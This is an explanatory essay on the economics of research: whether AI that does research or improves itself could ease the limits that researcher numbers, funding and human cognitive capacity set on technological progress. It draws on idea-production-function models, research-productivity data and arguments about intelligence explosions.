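# Whether self-improving technology could relieve the limits that money and researchers set on technological progress

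## What limits research, and what self-improving technology would change

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do with a given amount of labour, materials and machinery. Economists usually measure it as growth in total factor productivity, the part of a rise in output that more labour and capital do not explain. Much of this progress comes from research, in which people look for new ideas, test them, and turn the ones that work into products and methods. If research sets the pace of progress, anything that limits research also limits progress. A technology that could do research might ease these limits, and one that could improve itself might keep easing them. How much either would help depends on what is scarce now. The main candidates are the number of researchers, the money that pays for them and their equipment, and the mental capacity of each researcher.

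### People, money and minds

The number of researchers matters because many people can use the same idea at once. The economist Charles Jones (2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet program in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Somebody writes the code once and a million workers can use it at the same time, whereas giving those workers computers takes a million computers. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person, and the stock depends on how many people are looking for new ones. That number depends on births, how many people go into research, and years of training.

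Money and researchers are separate limits, though they are easily confused. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) divides a research budget into wages and machines, which include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory that has balanced its spending well gets about as much progress from its next dollar whether it hires or buys equipment, so its limit is money. Researchers are a separate limit when more money does not readily bring in more of them. If every laboratory in a field doubles its payroll at once, part of the increase goes into higher salaries for the same people. Economists try to correct for this when they measure *research effort*, the quantity of research work done in a year. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains one method, which is to divide spending by an estimate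 of researchers' wages. The correction is imperfect because the last person hired may be less productive than the average one.

*Cognitive capacity* means what a single mind can understand and devise, and adding minds does not raise it. Benjamin Jones describes a "burden of knowledge" in which each person can learn a smaller share of what humanity knows as the total grows, so researchers specialise ever more narrowly. A discovery that requires one person to understand two distant fields might then not be made, however many specialists work in each. Charles Jones doubts that schooling can be a lasting remedy, because twenty years of education make a researcher more productive by a fixed amount, and the next generation needs the same twenty years to reach the same level. For education alone to sustain exponential progress, a child whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as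 much per hour, and he sees essentially no evidence that this happens.

"Limited by" has a fairly precise sense in all this. Research is limited most by the input of which a little more would speed progress most. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the example of an air force in an essay that Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) excerpts: hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. Real cases are seldom so stark, and several limits can hold at once in different degrees. Take a laboratory that spends 60% of its budget on researchers and 40% on computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a laboratory picks its inputs to keep costs down, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from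 1% more of that input. So 1% more researchers would add 0.6%, and 1% more computing 0.4%. People are the tighter limit there, but computing is a limit too. (The rule covers only small changes, and spending shares reflect what the laboratory believes about its inputs, which may be wrong.)

The balance can also shift quickly. Anthropic's AI system, Claude, now writes most of the company's code, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the constraint has become how fast people can review it.

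### The idea production function

Economists link research effort to progress with an equation, the *idea production function*. In the form that Erdil and colleagues use, which goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. It can stand for the productivity of a whole economy or for something much narrower, such as how little computing a chess program needs to play at a given strength. R is research effort. θ (theta) is a constant that converts units of effort into units of growth, and nothing below depends on its value.

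λ (lambda) sets how much faster progress goes when effort rises. With λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. With λ = 0.75 it gives about 1.7 times the growth, because some of the additional researchers duplicate what others are already doing.

β (beta) sets how quickly further progress gets harder as technology advances. With β = 0 it never gets harder, and a research force of constant size produces the same percentage improvement every year for ever; Paul Romer's growth model of 1990 has this form. With β = 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth that a given effort yields to an eighth. *Research productivity*, which is growth divided by effort, then falls as technology advances, and economists have measured such falls in many fields.

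Together, λ and β determine how fast technology can grow steadily. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 3. Each time technology doubles, a society needs eight times the research effort to keep technology growing at the same rate. If effort rises by 4% a year, it takes about 52 years to multiply by eight, so technology can double about every 52 years, or grow by about 1.3% a year.

The general result comes from the same reasoning. The growth rate of A stays constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. The first rises at λ times the growth rate of R, the second at β times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives:

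steady growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to research effort*, written r. In the worked case, r is one third, and one third of 4% is 1.3%.

Those numbers have some empirical basis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, and rounds it to 4%. Charles Jones finds that a β of about 3 roughly fits the American economy if λ = 1. Other pairs fit about as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* later uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, which would put steady growth at 1.25%. Steady growth can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, but their separate values matter when effort jumps. A tenfold rise in effort would at first speed growth tenfold if λ = 1, but only 5.6-fold if λ = 3/4.

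A constant amount of research is not enough to keep technology improving at a steady rate. If effort stopped growing in the worked case, technology would still improve, but its growth rate would halve within 25 years and halve again over the next 50. After a century, technology would stand at about 1.7 times its starting level, compared with 3.8 times if effort had kept rising by 4% a year. This is why Charles Jones ties long-run growth to population. The share of people who do research and the years they spend in education can both rise for decades, but not forever. After that, only a growing population supplies more researchers.

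This analysis relies on a drastic simplification, because the equation combines people, equipment and computing into the single quantity R. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) separates research capital from research labour, which matters because a growing economy can keep adding equipment even when it cannot add people at the same rate. R is also hard to measure. The effort behind a chess program could include only its own developers or everyone who works on game-playing software, and if the developers had more and more computing power for their experiments, it is unclear how much of the progress to credit to them. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This reflects the limits of the data more than the nature of research, but it means that any particular estimates of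 λ and β should be given a wide margin of error.

The equation has no separate symbol for cognitive capacity. The simplest way to include a more capable mind is to count it as several ordinary researchers in R. But if some ideas are beyond any number of ordinary minds, this method will not account for that limit.

### What changes when a researcher can be copied

A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and must then be paid. A trained AI system is a set of files, so its operator can copy it onto as many computers as are available, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. If such systems can do research, R depends on the amount and cost of *compute*, the computing power that runs the copies, instead of on births, training and wages. Even then, in Benjamin Jones's model, a machine takes over a research task only if it delivers at least as much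 per dollar as a person would.

A one-time increase in research effort from copying AI would speed up technological growth only temporarily. Suppose AI multiplied research effort by ten overnight, after which effort went back to growing by 4% a year. In the worked case, technological growth would jump to 13% and then fall back towards 1.3%, leaving technology about 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, an enormous but one-time gain. To hold growth at 10% a year, effort would have to rise by 30% every year. Human populations cannot grow that fast, but the number of machines might, for as long as the supply of chips and electricity keeps up.

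Much therefore depends on whether better technology increases the research effort available for the next improvement. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who survey models of AI and growth, distinguish AI that lets capital "self-replicate", by taking over the production of goods, from AI that lets capital "self-improve", by adding to knowledge. They read the literature as suggesting that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both, with the additions to knowledge speeding growth further.

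### Tools, automated research and recursive self-improvement

People use "self-improving technology" for things that would affect R quite differently. A *tool*, such as a microscope, a statistics package or a chatbot that drafts a few lines of code, makes a researcher faster, perhaps much faster. But it does no research without her, so the supply of people still matters.

In *automated research*, a machine does tasks that a person would otherwise have done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a project in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) worked on an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings with one another. Automated research can have any subject, so it does not always improve the system that does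 it. For example, a system could design drugs without human help, but a new drug would not make the system better at designing the next one.

*Recursive self-improvement* closes that gap because AI systems improve AI systems, which then do the next round of improvement better. Cunningham and colleagues note that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which describes almost every technology since the first tools. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which it says has not yet been achieved.

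Current practice falls between those two definitions. By Anthropic's account, its staff began by copying snippets of code from chatbots, then let coding agents write and edit entire files, and now use agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Their use of AI has thus moved from tools into automated research. Because the research is about AI, some of the results feed into the next model, though people still make most of the decisions about what to work on.

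Under the equation, machines could do every task in AI research and still improve more slowly each year, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Progress could also accelerate while people still did some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the word "recursive" aside and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. *Intelligence explosion* commonly means recursive self-improvement in which each round comes faster than the last, but they reserve the term for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

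People disagree about what limits research today. One view is that researchers and money set the pace, so progress slows unless both keep growing. Another is that the limit is the human mind itself, whose capacity does not grow with more colleagues or bigger budgets. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil responds with *accelerating returns*, the thesis that technologies improve exponentially because each advance supplies tools and resources for the next. Those who expect an intelligence explosion respond that AI systems could do the research themselves and, in the simplest model, their progress would keep speeding up if r is above 1. Critics of both responses expect new limits to replace the old ones. They argue that where thinking cannot easily replace computing power or physical experiments, a shortage of these would hold back progress.

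## The case that researchers and money are the limit

If researchers and money set the pace of progress, more of both should bring more progress, even if the new researchers are no cleverer than today's. The main evidence is that for three centuries the number of scientists grew much faster than the population, and for roughly the second half of that time American incomes rose at a fairly constant rate. People who hold this view think the rise in incomes depended on the rise in research, and expect progress to slow when research effort stops growing.

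### Price and the growth of science

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price described this growth in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. Pendlebury recounts in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Price found the number of journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. A later edition of the book, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, puts the growth in the overall size of science at a factor of about 100,000 in three centuries.

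Price also calculated that about 87% of all the scientists who had ever lived were at work in the 1960s. The share would be the same in any profession that grew as fast. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each works for 45, the profession doubles three times during one career, so seven out of every eight people who ever joined it are still working.

Price knew this growth could not continue. Science Surf's *Doubling time* reports his remark that, on the trend of his time, there would soon be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He expected science to follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling.

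Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an article that Digital Scholarship excerpts, found that scientific output was apparently still growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction. But the number of papers can keep rising because researchers publish more often or because there are more journals to publish in. The number of researchers seems to have grown more slowly. It increased 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015 in China, Russia and the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* At that rate it doubles about every 23 years, much more slowly than Price's pace.

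The number of researchers is still far below its absolute ceiling, which is the whole population. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, counted nearly 9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018, roughly one person in 860. That number would have to double almost ten times to make everybody a researcher, and the world would presumably run out of people who are any good at research, or of money to pay them, much sooner.

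### How much past growth came from rising effort

In 1995, Charles Jones used the twentieth-century record to argue against growth models in which β is zero. In those models, having more researchers makes growth permanently faster. But the number of researchers had multiplied while growth had stayed about the same. American income per person grew by about 1.8% a year for 125 years, with only modest variation, such as 2.2% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74% after 1970.

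That constancy is also a problem for Jones's own model, as Charles Jones (2002) explains in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*. Between 1950 and 1993, the share of American workers who were scientists and engineers doing research tripled, from about 0.25% to more than 0.75%. The share of adults who had finished high school rose from under 25% in 1940 to over 80% in 1993. When β is above zero, a single rise in research effort makes growth jump and then fade, so growth should have faded somewhat.

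He answers that each rise raised growth temporarily, and the next came as the effect of the last was wearing off. Growth could therefore hold steady for decades at a rate above what the economy can sustain indefinitely. He compares this to an economy that invests a larger share of its output every year. It grows quickly while the share is rising, but the share cannot go above 100%.

Jones then divided American growth from 1950 to 1993 by source. In his model, the sustainable part comes from population growth in the countries close enough to the technological frontier to contribute new ideas. More people there means more researchers, even if the share who do research never changes. This sustainable part accounted for less than 20% of the total. The other 80% or more came from rising education and research intensity, both of which must eventually level off. In his 2021 paper, Jones finds much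 the same split for the period since 1950, but adds another source, declining misallocation. This roughly means that more people ended up in work that suited them. If population were the only source left, growth of 2% a year would fall to about 0.4%.

It is unclear when that would happen. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, calls the other sources inherently temporary. But Fernald and Jones, in *The Future of US Economic Growth*, think China, India and other emerging economies may keep the world's supply of researchers growing rapidly for another few decades. They add, more speculatively, that machines might replace some workers and raise growth.

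The weakness of this accounting is that it assumes research causes growth and then calculates how much growth to attribute to it. If the additional research had achieved nothing, the growth rate would also have stayed flat while the research force tripled. Jones's reading is more plausible, since inventions such as the transistor did require research, but the evidence for it has to come from particular technologies and from what happened when funding changed.

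If he is right, hiring more researchers advances technology slowly. Suppose that in the earlier example, with λ = 1, β = 3 and effort growing by 4% a year, the number of researchers doubles overnight and stays at twice its old path. After 10 years, technology is about 10% ahead of where it would have been. The lead grows to 18% after 25 years and eventually settles at 26%. A 26% gain in the productivity of a whole economy is very valuable, though it is much smaller than the doubling in researchers that produced it.

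### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* For each technology, they divided its rate of improvement by the research effort behind it and followed that ratio over several decades. In most cases they measured effort as research spending divided by the average earnings of people with at least four years of college. For computer chips, they used Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and collected the research budgets of more than 35 companies. For a conglomerate such as Toshiba, they counted only a fraction of the budget, based on the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. Keeping chip density on its doubling schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

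For crops, they compared average yields on American farms with public and private spending on research into each crop. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat all roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research effort mostly rose much faster.

For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and his co-authors measured progress by the years of life that falling death rates saved, and effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on the disease. In the mid-1980s, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. Productivity in cancer research had risen in the decade before this decline. For new drugs, they measured progress by the number of approvals. Research effort rose ninefold from 1970. Approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered,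 and by 2014 were down by a factor of five from 1970.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compared growth in total factor productivity with investment in research and other intellectual property across the American economy. It found that research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

These numbers depend partly on the wage used to convert research spending into a number of researchers. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, in which case graduate pay understates how fast the cost of a researcher of constant quality has risen. Bloom and colleagues therefore redid their calculations with other wage measures. The table shows some of the results from dividing spending by GDP per person, with β calculated assuming λ = 1.

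| Field | Years | Change in research productivity per year | Halving time | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.4% | 16 years | 2.6 |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | −5.6% | 12 years | 0.2 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.4% | 28 years | 1.5 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.7% | 8 years | 6.3 |
| Corn, seed and crop-protection research | 1969–2009 | −5.0% | 14 years | 3.7 |
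| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −2.2% | 32 years | 1.6 |
| Cotton, seed and crop-protection research | 1969–2009 | +2.4% | none (rising) | −1.8 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −2.4% | 29 years | not given |
| Sales per employee, listed companies | three decades | −3.8% | 18 years | 0.9 |

The decline in the whole economy is slower when measured this way, but nearly every field still shows a decline. Cotton is the exception, and only on the broader count of research.

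Research productivity halved quickly for chips despite their small β because β measures how much harder research gets per unit of progress, and chips made an extraordinary amount of progress. With β = 0.2, each doubling of density needs only about 15% more research effort than the one before, but density doubled about twenty times over the period, which compounds to a very large increase. Corn yields rose slowly, and with β = 6.3, the effort needed to maintain the same growth rate would rise nearly 80-fold with each doubling of yield. For the whole economy, with β = 2.6, it would rise about sixfold. So although ideas are getting harder to find in all these cases, the difficulty rises much faster with progress in some than in others, and the returns to research effort, λ/β, are much higher for chips than for the economy.

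The measures behind this result are imperfect. Counting drugs ignores how important each one is, a limitation noted in the appendix, and crop yields depend on weather and pests as well as seeds. Growth in total factor productivity reflects many things besides new ideas. But a direct count of American researchers rose at nearly the same rate as the spending-based measure, so the result probably does not come from converting spending into numbers of researchers. A follow-up by Böing and Hünermund (2020), cited by the blog Nintil, applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and found declines there too.

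### Whether the ideas are running out

One could take these figures as an argument against hiring more researchers. If each researcher achieves less every decade, perhaps little is left to find, and the work of additional researchers would mostly be wasted.

That does not follow in the idea production function. Growth falls as technology advances, because of β, but more research effort still raises it at any given level of technology. Ideas can be getting harder to find even though more people would find more of them. On this account, growth was flat in the twentieth century because rising effort roughly cancelled falling productivity. The situation would be different if the stock of discoveries were finite. François Chollet, an AI researcher, gave a simple model of this in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance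 and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each with the same amount of effort available, and pick the most valuable set of discoveries that remain. Early researchers take the discoveries that are both important and easy, so the first contributed 801 points of importance, averaged over 100 runs, while the second contributed 310 and the third 246.

Chollet concluded that exponentially growing resources had produced only linear progress in science. He thought physics may have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. That is a judgement about understanding, so it is hard to check against Bloom's numbers, which concern things like yields and transistor counts. Chollet also acknowledged that he had no data behind his random distributions, and that progress would be proportional to effort if the supply of discoveries were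 unlimited. New fields lead to new discoveries, but he thinks important new fields, like discoveries, become harder to find.

Even in his model, the second and third researchers add a good deal. Adding people stops helping only when the pool is nearly empty. In the idea production function, the pool never empties. A research force of constant size makes slower and slower progress, but it eventually passes every level. Past data cannot rule out a ceiling, but economy-wide research productivity has been falling since the 1930s without growth stopping, which is some evidence that any ceiling is not close.

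Other economists doubt that ideas have become harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that Bloom and his co-authors measure growth rather than ideas, and assume that ideas turn into growth one for one. Fort and her co-authors linked 1977–2021 Census records on American private-sector employers to the patents those firms received, so they could study how research produces ideas separately from how ideas produce growth.

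Their data show the familiar pattern, in which research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. Earlier studies had found a decline, and Fort and her co-authors find one too when they look only at companies listed on the stock market, but it disappears when they include unlisted companies. They also estimated how a firm's patents respond to its research spending. In the late 1970s, 10% more spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s with nearly 5% more. Firms whose patents grew faster also grew faster, and this link did not weaken. Growth from sources other than a firm's own patents did decline. Fort and her co-authors suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

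Patents are an unreliable measure of ideas. Many ideas are never patented, and the mix of firms that patent has changed. Manufacturers' share of "breakthrough" patents fell from 73% to 12%, while information, management and professional-service firms came to hold 66%. A software patent and a chemical patent may not represent comparable amounts of progress. The estimates are also not causal, as the authors acknowledge. If they are right, an additional research dollar buys at least as many ideas as it did in the 1970s, which strengthens the case for hiring more researchers. But they would also mean that something outside the laboratory is holding growth back, which weakens the case because more researchers might not fix that.

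### Whether money or people run short first

A laboratory with more money can hire researchers away from its neighbours, but a whole country cannot quickly increase its supply of researchers, because training a scientist takes years. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. Using American survey data on wages, the economist Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, above all for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defence. He concluded that conventional estimates of how effective such spending is may therefore be 30 to 50% too high. Higher salaries also make research more expensive for firms that receive no government money, so some of them do less of it.

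Paul Romer argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2000) that universities' own arrangements limited the supply of scientists. American governments had subsidised demand without asking whether universities would train more of them. Romer proposed programmes to increase the number of science and engineering graduates.

Adding research jobs would help less if everyone suited to research were already doing it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), whose work Fort and colleagues cite, show that average researcher productivity falls when a growing share of workers chooses research over production, because people differ in how good they are at research. They regard this decline as temporary. It would mean that part of the apparent increase in the difficulty of finding ideas comes from a change in who does research.

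There is good evidence, however, that many suitable people never become researchers. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule's *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) followed contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, into adult life. Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries and received 56% fewer citations. The scores roughly measure talent at about eighteen, so the gap is hard to attribute to ability.

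In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found something similar within one rich country by linking patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and differences in early test scores explained only part of the gap. If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families, the United States would have about four times as many inventors. This is more an upper bound than a forecast, since no known policy would close the whole gap. But if research effort worldwide did rise fourfold with no loss of quality, technology in the worked case would end up about 60% ahead of its old path, without any individual becoming more capable.

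Finding and training such people costs money, so money is arguably the tighter limit over a few decades, even though the supply of scientists is tighter over a few years. Studies of funding changes also suggest that more funding leads to more progress, despite the effect on wages. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Funders put money where they already expect discoveries, so the study used quirks in the NIH's rules for ranking applications that gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An additional $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private companies.

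Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens tried to measure the effect of government research funding on the whole economy in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They classified the significant changes in research budgets at five large American federal agencies since the Second World War to identify those that were not a response to the state of the economy. Business productivity rose after increases in non-defence research funding, but only in the long run. They estimate a return of 140 to 210%, far above what ordinary investments earn, which would mean that the government spends much too little on research. Estimates like this rest on a limited number of historical episodes and on effects that take many years to appear, so the exact figure deserves some suspicion. But they are evidence that changes in research funding lead to changes in productivity, which growth accounting cannot show.

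Global research spending was already close to $3 trillion in 2023, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. But public budgets can also fall. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health by about 40% and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, by more than half. Congress rejected most of these cuts in early 2026 and kept both agencies' budgets fairly close to 2025 levels.

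## The case that human cognitive capacity is the limit

Bigger budgets and wider recruitment add more human researchers, but do not raise the limits of human ability. If some discoveries are beyond those limits, or if humans can make them only very slowly, hiring more researchers will do little to help. On this view, cognitive capacity limits progress, and more capable minds would speed it up far more than additional ones. Proponents argue mainly from comparisons between species and from what a smarter machine might design, but the best data come from the patent records of ordinary inventors.

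### Better minds, faster minds and more minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that progress would become much faster once something more intelligent than people drove it. He based this on a comparison with evolution. Animals often adapt to a new problem no faster than natural selection works, because they have to test each solution in the world. People can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected the step from people to superhuman machines to be as large as the step from animals to people.

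Vernor Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running on a faster computer "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a different sort of mind, not just a faster one, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of its experience would add up to any human insight.

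The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter. Hiring researchers moves the world towards the collective kind, but people who think cognitive capacity is the limit believe research needs the quality kind. Speed falls between the two, because it helps with a long train of thought that one person has to follow alone but doesn't produce ideas that the person could never have had otherwise. Bostrom also argues that any of the three could in time build the other two. If so, enough ordinary minds might eventually produce better ones, and relieving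 the limit on the number of researchers would also relieve the limit on capacity.

Vinge also expected that if machines never became intelligent, computer hardware would begin to level off early in the 2000s, because people could not automate the complex design work behind each new generation. Human cognitive capacity would then clearly have limited progress. But the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling past that date, as research staffs grew much larger and software took over much of the layout.

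### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Better minds would have to come from something other than human reproduction, which only supplies more minds at the human level. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined whether machines could create them. The statistician I. J. Good had earlier argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one. Chalmers set out the premises of this argument so that critics would have to say which one they reject.

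Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as she is beyond a mouse. He judges intelligence by behaviour, so the argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious, and greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. The premises are:

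1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, within decades.

Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. A war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which engineers could in principle simulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan should produce it much faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Almost every computer program has room for improvement, and so do machine-learning algorithms. Such methods are "extendible", meaning that improving them yields a more intelligent system. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, since nobody knows how to refine it to produce geniuses.

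The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some margin. If it can design a successor that exceeds it by the same margin, and each successor can do the same, the process will eventually produce AI++. This reasoning requires what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

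Chalmers's argument depends on the gains being "proportionate". If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence multiplies a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. The thesis must hold for some type of machine over enough generations to far surpass human intelligence, but it need not hold for every possible machine or forever.

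His evidence is brief. He expects a 10% improvement in the relevant abilities to lead to many intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a next improvement of more than 10%. As an example, he suggests that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had a relatively small advantage in design capacity over an average person, but designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the very early history of computing, when most of the easy discoveries still lay ahead. He grants that returns may be constant or even rising at such a moment, but denies that they stay that way through many rounds of improvement, which a single observation cannot show. He also objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design capacity. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were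 more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing a computer. If the comparison concerns design capacity throughout, it is not obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything at all.

The point about a single observation seems right, and it leaves the thesis with little support at the levels where Chalmers needs it. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that cognitive capacity limits research today. A machine 10% more capable than any person might find things that no person could, even if the best successor it could build were only 5% more capable than itself.

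Chalmers also shows that his argument needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link from that ability to others that people care about. It does not require a single quantity called intelligence. Runaway improvement in programming would do little for medicine unless the ability to do medical research, or at least to build systems that can do it, also improved. Chalmers regards the strength of such links as an open question.

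In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recounts a teacher's parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a teaching explosion. Chalmers suspects that this fails because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better, and because the brain's capacity would eventually limit the gains. Human education may therefore be a case where the proportionality thesis fails. That would support the view that cognitive capacity is the limit, since the pupils' brains stay the same size.

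### What the evolution of the brain suggests

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks for evidence in human evolution. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people can do things far beyond a chimpanzee's abilities. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to better mental "algorithms". About five million years of evolution separate *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, from modern humans. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so he thinks modern humans would have evolved in much less time if a bigger brain had been enough.

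His main conclusion is that large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially larger brains. The hominid record is some evidence against the view that each further step in intelligence will take vastly more hardware than the last.

He draws a second conclusion from the brain's energy use, which is roughly 20% of the body's total. The body could have used that energy for something else, such as the immune system. Suppose a mutation makes thinking more efficient. If the animal already thinks as well as it needs to, evolution will shrink the brain and save the energy, much as a person with a bright enough room spends less on lighting after buying better bulbs. Hominid brains grew instead, so over that period additional brain tissue must have kept improving thinking, and the additional thinking must have kept adding enough surviving offspring to outweigh the energy it used.

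This is evidence against returns collapsing just above the level of an ape, but it tells us little about returns above the human level. Yudkowsky points out that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so there was probably no strong selection for brain size in recent evolutionary history. Childbirth may have limited brain size, more intelligence may have stopped helping people reproduce, or more brain tissue may have stopped adding intelligence, and the fossils don't show which. He also notes that the record is biased, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study how hard it was to evolve.

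It is also unclear how much of humanity's success to credit to better brains. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can talk and write. Yudkowsky concedes that we can't credit the individual brain with whatever we attribute to population or writing. Once language lets a species accumulate knowledge across generations, a further rise in intelligence might never again bring such a leap. In response, he imagines chimpanzees with brain devices that transfer skills directly from one to another. He argues that they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years, and that writing helped humans only because their minds were able to use it.

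### How one mind's limit shows up as a need for more people

Species comparisons cannot show whether human capacity is holding research back now, but inventors' careers offer better evidence. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Benjamin Jones, 2008) starts from the fact that knowledge, unlike equipment, does not pass easily between people. Every inventor is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate. As there is more to learn, inventors can study for longer and specialise, and narrow experts need colleagues.

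He tested this on about 2.1 million patents that the United States issued between 1975 and 1999, using inventors' names to follow their careers. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. It rose in all 36 categories of technology, and in both companies and governments, so a shift towards fields with larger teams does not explain the increase.

Jones found inventors' ages by matching their names and postal codes to a public website of birthdays. Among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. He measured specialisation by how often inventors working alone changed fields between consecutive patents, and this rate fell steeply from 1975 to 1993. He counted only pairs of applications less than three years apart. Without that rule, inventors near the end of the records would have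 seemed more specialised simply because they had less time to switch fields.

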